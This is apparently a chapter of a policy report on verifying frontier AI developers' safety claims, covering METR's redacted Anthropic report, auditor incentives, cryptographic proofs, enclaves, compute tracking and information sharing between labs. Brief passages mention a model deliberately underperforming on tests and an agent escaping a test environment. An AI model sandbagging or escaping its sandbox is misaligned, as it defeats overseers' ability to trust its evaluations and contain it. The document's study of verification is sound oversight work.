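METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows how much redaction can affect a finding. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. The project was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

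In its redaction statement, which appears in German translation in METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says it could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

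Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism but defended the redactions. In comments published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because in racing models information about capabilities can sometimes make development more dangerous, and information about how to speed up research could do so more directly. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost any evidence about the speed-up, so it would be more convincing if a second evaluator could check the redacted material in confidence.

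The report's finding that Anthropic was speeding up did not clearly go against the company's interests. Its chief executive was calling for slower progress, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may regard faster progress as good news. Stronger evidence of independence came from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Outsiders who have seen a company's internal data are better able to hold it to its promises than people who have read only its published policy.

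### Who chooses and who pays

An auditor's incentives depend on who can replace it. Suppose an audit company, Cedar, makes $1 million a year from auditing Alder and expects to keep the work for five more years. A critical report would create a 60% chance that Alder hires another auditor, so honesty would cost Cedar about $3 million on average. Cedar would lose less by writing a falsely favourable report, which has a 5% chance of being exposed and costing it $20 million in other business, or $1 million on average.

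A regulator could change this by raising the chance of exposure above 15%, so that a false report would cost Cedar more than $3 million on average. It could instead take away Alder's power to replace Cedar. Cedar would then lose nothing by being honest, so even a 5% chance of exposure would give it a reason to tell the truth.

Reputation can keep the go-betweens in Kydd's model honest, but it doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An evaluator hired by the company it assesses may lose work by being too honest. An unpaid evaluator like METR risks losing its next invitation rather than a fee. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

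The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, often paying less than a proper audit would have cost, and some auditors apparently never took all the measurements. This happened even though auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

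Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants in each region for a different system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
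2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

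The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers ordered unannounced back-checks at some of them too, to compare reported pollution with true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80%. The same result held when Duflo and colleagues compared auditors working under both systems at once, so the new system seems to have changed how auditors behaved rather than which auditors did the work.

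Pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report exposed these plants to the greatest punishment. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

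The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in addition to the other changes. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few frontier developers and few evaluators who could assess them. The regulator could let developers object to an assigned evaluator on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest if it also advises a competitor, and then draw another name. It would also need to address other reasons evaluators might have to please developers. An auditor who hopes to work for Alder next year has such a reason whoever pays for the audit, so a temporary ban on taking such jobs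 after an audit would help. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

Back-checks are also harder for AI. A second team could measure the same chimney two weeks later, but an AI developer may have replaced or deactivated the model by then, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. The developer would have to preserve the exact version, along with the tools and settings of the original test. AI might then be easier to back-check than pollution, because a second team could repeat the same test hundreds of times. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

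Payment is the easiest part to copy, since a legislature could charge each developer a fee and let a public body hire evaluators with the money. Government control also has risks, as the pressure on CAISSI shows, so the law would need to protect evaluators' right to publish against interference by officials as well as companies.

Legislators in several states have taken up auditing, including in Illinois's SB 315. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. If several bodies had won approval, developers could have chosen the most lenient, much as Gujarat's plants could shop for a cheap and friendly auditor. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's approval, but that would have limited the problem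 only if somebody checked the certificates. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted complaints of misconduct.

Neither bill, in that form, would have assigned auditors to developers or paid them from a common fund. A public register would help a regulator find auditors with a history of complaints, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified and could lose their licences. Complaints also depend on somebody noticing a false report, and the people best placed to notice are often the developer and auditor who agreed on it. Routine back-checks would catch some of these reports without a complaint.

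## Technical proofs that keep secrets

A developer and its auditor can agree on a false report when nobody else sees the evidence behind it. Cryptographic tools can reduce this problem by letting a developer prove a fact about a model, such as its test score, to people who never see the model.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, sets such tools alongside more familiar kinds of oversight. It recommends ten mechanisms for making "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence. Four are institutional: outside audits, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses), bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and sharing incidents. Three concern software: audit trails, research on interpreting models, and privacy-preserving machine learning. The other three concern hardware: secure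 chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics, who often can't afford to check companies' claims. Brundage and his co-authors add that verification alone would not be enough, because some important claims can't be verified and somebody still has to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### Committing to an answer

A *hash function* turns any file into a number, called its hash, that serves as a fingerprint. A developer can use a hash to commit to an answer now and reveal the answer later.

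Suppose Alder wants to be able to prove in June that it already knew in March that its model had succeeded at nineteen of forty break-ins. A toy version works like this:

1. Alder puts the score, 19, in front of a random secret number, 4827, to make 194,827.
2. It squares the result, divides by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, 8,229.
3. It sends 8,229 to its regulator, which records the date.
4. In June, Alder reveals the score and the secret number, and the regulator repeats the calculation.

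If Alder claimed in June that the score was five, the calculation would start from 54,827 and give 7,206, so the regulator would know that something had changed. The secret number matters because there are only 41 possible scores, and without it anyone who saw the commitment could try them all.

This toy function is too weak for real use, since Alder could claim five with a secret number of 4729 and get 8,229 again. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody has found a practical way to produce two inputs with the same output.

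Alder can also commit to a model by hashing the file that contains its weights. A developer that deactivates a model after an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, could publish the hash first. If the developer later restored the model for a second team of investigators, they could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

A commitment stops Alder from changing its answer, but the answer may have been false from the start. Alder could also submit two commitments, one to the number nineteen and one to the number five, and open only the second. The regulator therefore needs a register that accepts one commitment per test, and a rule for developers that refuse to open theirs.

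Rival governments may not trust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking warheads under a treaty. The prototype combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely on the other's alone.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A developer can protect a log by chaining hashes together. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing entry 500 changes every hash from that point on. If Alder sends the latest hash to its regulator every hour and later deletes an embarrassing entry, the log will no longer match the hashes the regulator holds.

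Alder can also arrange the hashes as a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. It can then prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, while keeping the other entries secret.

When METR checked whether OpenAI had handed over the relevant transcripts, it relied on OpenAI's list of agents' messages being complete. If someone outside OpenAI had held hourly hashes of the log, METR could have confirmed that nobody had removed messages from it since July.

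The chain cannot reveal events that the log never recorded, so if Alder leaves one server out of the logging system, the chain will still look intact. And if Alder keeps all the hashes itself, it can delete an entry and rebuild the chain. An outside body therefore has to hold the hashes and set rules on what developers must log, and inspectors have to look for machines that don't comply.

### Sealed computers

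A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or tamper with. It can prove to someone far away which program it is running, which is called *remote attestation*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the steps. The person checking sends a random number. The processor puts this number and a hash of the program in a report, then signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

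Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to let a developer and an auditor run a test without showing each other their secrets:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts up, creates an encryption key and attests to the program it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted.
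4. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the overall result.
5. It signs a certificate that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.

The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to answer them.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in Amazon enclaves without GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. It processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost.

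Some newer GPUs support enclaves directly, with a much smaller loss of speed. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss on Nvidia's H100. They also ran models of up to 70 billion parameters in enclaves on ordinary processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the loss on the newer B200 at 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures.

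Compression lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam, from 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU to 51.4% for the compressed version in the enclave. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike.

Enclaves also require trust in the hardware manufacturer, because anyone who stole its signing key could forge certificates. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which need physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from different manufacturers and letting people choose which certificate to believe. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the model and the test, so breaking any one enclave would leak both.

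### How to check a warhead without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea for computers, but in 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston showed that it could also be used to verify nuclear warheads. When a country dismantles warheads under a treaty, inspectors need to know that the warheads are real, but the country doesn't want to reveal their design.

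The host starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and claims that a second object is identical. It exposes two films with a negative of the warhead's radiation image and seals each in a box. The inspector randomly chooses which box goes behind which object, and radiation then passes through both objects onto the films. If the objects and negatives all match, the new images cancel the negatives and both films come out plain grey, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

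A fake would leave a pattern on a normal film. The host could prepare a special film to match the fake, but half the time the inspector would put that film behind the real warhead, where it would show a pattern. The host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection in five independent rounds.

*ZKPs* (2020) describes an experimental version from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) develops the idea further. The test proves only that two objects match. If the reference is also a fake, the films will still come out grey, so inspectors might insist on choosing the reference themselves from a missile in service.

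### Proving a score with mathematics

To prove a claim about an AI model, the developer turns the model's whole calculation into equations between polynomials, which hold only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the checker tests one point chosen at random from a billion, a false equation has at most a one in ten million chance of passing. The developer also mixes random numbers into the proof so that the checker learns nothing about the model's weights.

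South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used this kind of proof to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated benchmark score. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a version for language models that keeps the developer from preparing for the test:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable.
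2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test's text and send it over.
4. The developer runs the model and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks that the proof is valid, that it refers to the committed weights and that the score is in the acceptable range.

Proving the main parts of the calculation would take an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, an exam of 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU. The estimate comes from timing the parts separately on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer. The auditor's check would take less than half a second.

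Other systems prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. A developer could prove a test score by combining many such proofs with a calculation of the score. The largest of these systems is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system that covers longer texts but does not fully hide the weights.

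| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models with about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (Qwen2.5) | About 110 tokens per second |
| Computing time compared with running the model normally | 41 to 50 times | About 72 to 94 times |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
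| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scaled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model by covering only a sample of its layers, though it reports just one run at that size.

Proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model used with FlashProve. At its average speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

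A developer could further reduce the computing needed by proving only a random sample of its replies. If it proved one reply in a thousand, FlashProve would add roughly 7–9% to its computing time. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, customers would need proofs of about 300 replies for a 95% chance of catching it. They would have to choose those replies at random after the developer had sent them.

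However, these proofs are poorly suited to ordinary replies. FlashProve and Sable both replace a model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the small rounding differences can change which word comes next. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version of the model at every token. Solberg notes that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. At that rate, if each position were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. A developer would need to either serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept a looser check that proves less.

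FlashProve's short texts are a bigger obstacle to proving the results of dangerous-capability tests. An agent breaking into a network may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each action depends on what came before. Even with longer texts, a proof would cover only what the model wrote, not whether Alder's simulated network responded properly or whether the break-in succeeded. The results of multiple-choice exams are much easier to prove, but these exams are often worse tests.

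The proof software also needs checking. Anthropic's team used a program called Lean to verify the mathematics behind FlashProve, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the verified design and the running code all match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor for commercial services. It would need about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

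### Checking how someone trained a model

A score describes a finished model, but a government may also want to know how much computing power and what data a company used to train it. Proving every step of training mathematically is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image model with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

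In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a three-part approach that requires less computation. Much later research builds on it.

The first is on each AI chip, which at random moments stores a hash of whatever part of the model is in its memory. The chip's owner can't predict these moments, so they can't swap in a harmless model beforehand.

The second is in the data centre. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. At first it gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript. It later supplies the real transcript on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors rerun a few random segments and check that each leads from one saved copy of the model to the next, and that the transcript accounts for the hashes on the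 chips.

The third is in the supply chain. Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about. Shavit thought this was feasible because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. In one of Shavit's examples, a company has 100,000 H100 chips and uses about 4,030 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly above California's threshold for a frontier model. Each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, so it has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of storing at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. The chance that *n* inspected chips all miss it is (1 − 0.038)^*n*, so inspecting five chips a month, or 60 over the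 year, would reduce the chance of missing the run to about 10%.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A run the size of GPT-3's would need only ten of the 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year.

Shavit also listed several unsolved problems. A developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same stored hashes. It could split one long run into several short ones, although inspectors could prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that they can check. Firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

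Later researchers have worked on parts of the scheme, including the problem that an honest rerun may not match the original. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. If inspectors allow for such differences, a cheat can hide small changes within the allowance. Badash and colleagues are working on ways to reproduce each chip's rounding exactly, which would let inspectors demand a perfect match.

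*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses false transcripts by combining reruns with an account of how much work the known chips have done. This accounting limits the computing power available for forgery. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a processor to each AI chip to issue "receipts" for the chip's calculations, which could be added up to give the total computing power used for a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that storing hashes of a model on chips was one to five years away. So far this work has produced designs and tests of components, but not a system that inspectors could use.

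### What a valid proof leaves open

If Alder's forty break-ins are too easy, or its model deliberately does badly on them, even a perfect proof will certify a misleading score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate from their system is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of safety. An independent body still has to design the test, keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to a model, and replace them once developers have seen them.

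Alder could also commit to a cautious model, prove its score and then use a different one. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026*, on verifying AI, thought that proving which version of a model is running was technically feasible and commercially useful. FlashProve could give customers this proof if Alder published the fingerprint of the model that outside evaluators had tested. But Alder's own engineers might use a version without safeguards, and customers couldn't ask for proofs of what that version wrote. A regulator would need the power to require those proofs and to inspect the servers.

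No calculation can prove that Alder has no other computers. The best evidence comes from the chip directory and from inspectors who look for buildings that use a lot of power. Even these methods would miss models trained on many consumer graphics cards or on AI chips sold before the tracking began.

The hardware also needs independent checks, especially when rivals rely on it. A Chinese official has little reason to trust a certificate signed with an American chipmaker's key, since the American government might be able to obtain the key. Shavit recommends publishing the designs of the chips' security components so that each side can look for hidden weaknesses. But the chip in the data centre may not match the published design, and its owner has unlimited time to tamper with it unobserved. Inspectors would therefore need to examine a random sample of chips for tampering, perhaps at a neutral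 site, since the access needed to prove compliance can also expose secrets.

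## Information sharing between competing companies

Competing AI developers can make unusually good use of each other's warnings because they build similar models and employ people who understand the same attacks. But they can also use what they learn to catch up or win customers. The exchanges best known to outsiders have concerned released models or common enemies, which are the easiest topics for rivals to discuss.

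### Why companies wait for others to report

Suppose five competing AI developers each discover one serious jailbreak a year, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Writing up a discovery and having lawyers review it costs $2 million, and the report saves each of the other four companies $1 million. If all five report, each saves $4 million from the others' reports and spends $2 million on its own, for a net gain of $2 million. But a company could gain the full $4 million by reading the others' reports and writing none. If every company reasons this way, none of them reports and each misses out on the $2 million gain.

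Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed this kind of free-riding in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. They showed that companies that share security information spend less on their own security, but may still end up safer because each benefits from what the others learn. Without some further incentive, however, each company will try to rely on the others and withhold its own findings, and they will all spend too little.

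Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive reports would help. In the example, reporting would then be worth $2 million to Alder, compared with nothing for staying silent. Alder might still qualify by filing trivial reports, so somebody would have to judge the quality of what companies file.

Alder's incentive also depends on what happens when Birch fails. Alder has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw the two companies share if Birch's customers would move to Alder. But it has a reason to warn Birch if a disaster there would frighten customers away from AI agents altogether or bring strict new rules for everyone.

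Esther Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985) considers competitors who each know something about market demand and decide in advance whether to share it. When they compete by choosing how much to produce, each does better by keeping its information secret.

For example, suppose Alder and Birch must decide how much computing capacity to offer customers. The price per unit is 60 minus their combined capacity in a weak market and 120 minus their combined capacity in a strong one. The two markets are equally likely, only Alder knows which one they face, and capacity costs nothing.

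| | Alder's profit in a weak market | Alder's profit in a strong market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps the forecast secret | 225 | 2,025 | 1,125 |
| Alder always shares it | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

Sharing helps Alder in a weak market, because Birch cuts back, but hurts it more in a strong market, because Birch expands. The result can reverse when companies compete by setting prices. In *Collusion and the Incentives for Information Sharing* (1983), Richard Clarke drew a lesson for regulators from models like this one: if competitors lose by sharing such data honestly, companies that share it anyway may be colluding.

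### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
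- threats, such as the people trying to break into models and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum has published only an outline of how members share reports. A member with a finding in one of these categories decides whether to share it. If it does, it sends a report through a confidential channel to the other members, where it is meant to reach the teams working on that risk. According to the Forum's issue brief of May 2026, recipients may use the report only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests, monitoring or plans for handling incidents.

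The limits on use would be hard to enforce. An engineer who learns that Birch's newest model can find software flaws on its own won't forget this when planning Alder's next model. In some models of AI races, that knowledge makes development more dangerous. The full agreement is also not public. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* said this made it impossible to tell whether or how the companies would enforce it.

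By February 2026, members had told each other about security flaws and shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum says the exchanges have made members' models safer. It has not published how many reports members sent, who sent them or what changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the six are free-riding.

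The best-documented use of the channel protects the companies' profits as well as their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about *adversarial distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one without its owner's permission. This is a safety concern because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But all three companies also lose customers to the copies, so they have a much stronger incentive to cooperate on distillation than on a flaw that embarrasses only one of them.

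The agreement leaves out important developers, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers, starting in 2026.

The issue brief also warns that companies will hold back if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Suppose Birch tells Alder about a flaw, and Alder checks its own model and finds that the flaw has already caused harm. Alder may now have to file an incident report that it could have avoided by not checking. A safe harbour could waive fines for developers that check promptly after a competitor's warning, while still requiring them to report what they find.

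### Sharing centres in other industries

Banks and electricity companies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks for decades through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A bank can report an attack to the financial industry's centre, anonymously if it prefers. Analysts there pass on technical details, such as the internet address the attacker used, with a colour-coded label showing how widely recipients may share them. Another bank can then block the address without learning which bank was attacked.

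The electricity industry's information-sharing centre is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces reliability standards. The corporation keeps the centre's staff separate from its enforcement staff so that utilities can report problems without incriminating themselves.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) instead recommends a centre where frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence about threats. A hospital mostly needs to know which attacks to block, while a developer might need classified information about a foreign agency trying to tamper with its training data. One centre could serve both groups if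 it kept the two kinds of information separate.

The AI-ISAC still appears to be only a plan, and the industry is not pressing for it. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). His job gives him an interest in that conclusion, though he is right that trust takes time to build. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness.

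### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results that August. Each company accessed the other's models through the ordinary developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so they wouldn't block the tests.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at keeping their operators' instructions secret but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions,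 which kept their errors down. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic gained nothing commercially by saying that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude, which makes that finding more believable. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

The tests covered only models that customers could already use, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Each company had also developed its tests largely on its own models, so some differences in scores may reflect how well a model suited the test. The cooperation was also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

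### How nuclear operators police each other

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators there. They made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

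American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains how it worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which include experienced staff from other utilities, regularly visit each plant to watch people work and inspect equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run company has to face their peers.

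Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute, up to a limit, if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers.

Even so, INPO struggled to change a company that ignored it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the NRC had shown what could happen to a company that resisted it.

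Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and INPO probably contributed. But the NRC also tightened its rules during that period and operators gained experience, so one can't tell from the decline alone how much the peer inspections helped.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Partly, since customers can switch to a rival |
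| Peers inspect each other | Regular visits to every plant | One published exchange of tests |
| Chief executives see comparable ratings | Yes | No known equivalent |
| Insurance costs depend on conduct | Yes | No comparable industry insurer |
| A regulator can stop operations | Yes | In the EU, which can order a model off the market, but no comparable federal power in the US |

The lack of an insurer might be the easiest gap to fill. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example had to share the cost of any serious accident equally. If a warning from Alder cut the chance of a $500 million accident at Birch by 5 percentage points, it would save the group $25 million on average, including $5 million for Alder. That exceeds the $2 million cost of the report, so Alder would send it. But Birch would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents, so it might become careless. Premiums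 based on inspections would counter this, as they do for nuclear plants.

Competition is harder to change. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could show a visiting engineer their control room without losing customers. An engineer from one AI developer who spent two weeks inside a rival would learn valuable secrets. AI developers would probably need independent inspectors instead, but they could keep the utilities' practice of having chief executives meet privately to compare results.

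In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold safety reports that INPO had volunteered, because INPO did not customarily release such reports to the public. Meserole asks for similar clarity about when the public could obtain information that AI companies volunteer to the government. Secrecy may make reports franker, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the peers are being strict.

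### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including bare agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

Competing companies can share warnings with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens model flaws, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques to cyber threats. Sharing information about model capabilities, release timing and spending on training is riskier, because competitors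 could use it to coordinate their plans.

| What Alder tells Birch | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| "This jailbreak works, and here is a fix" | Low |
| "An agent escaped through this flaw in a test environment" | Low |
| "Our unreleased model scored nineteen on this hacking test" | Moderate |
| "We will release that model in March" | High |
| "We will delay it if you delay yours" | Highest |

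The Forum's "capabilities of concern" fall near the middle of this table. A company could reduce the risk by sharing the test and a general warning that models can now pass it, without saying which of its models passed or when it plans to release that model.

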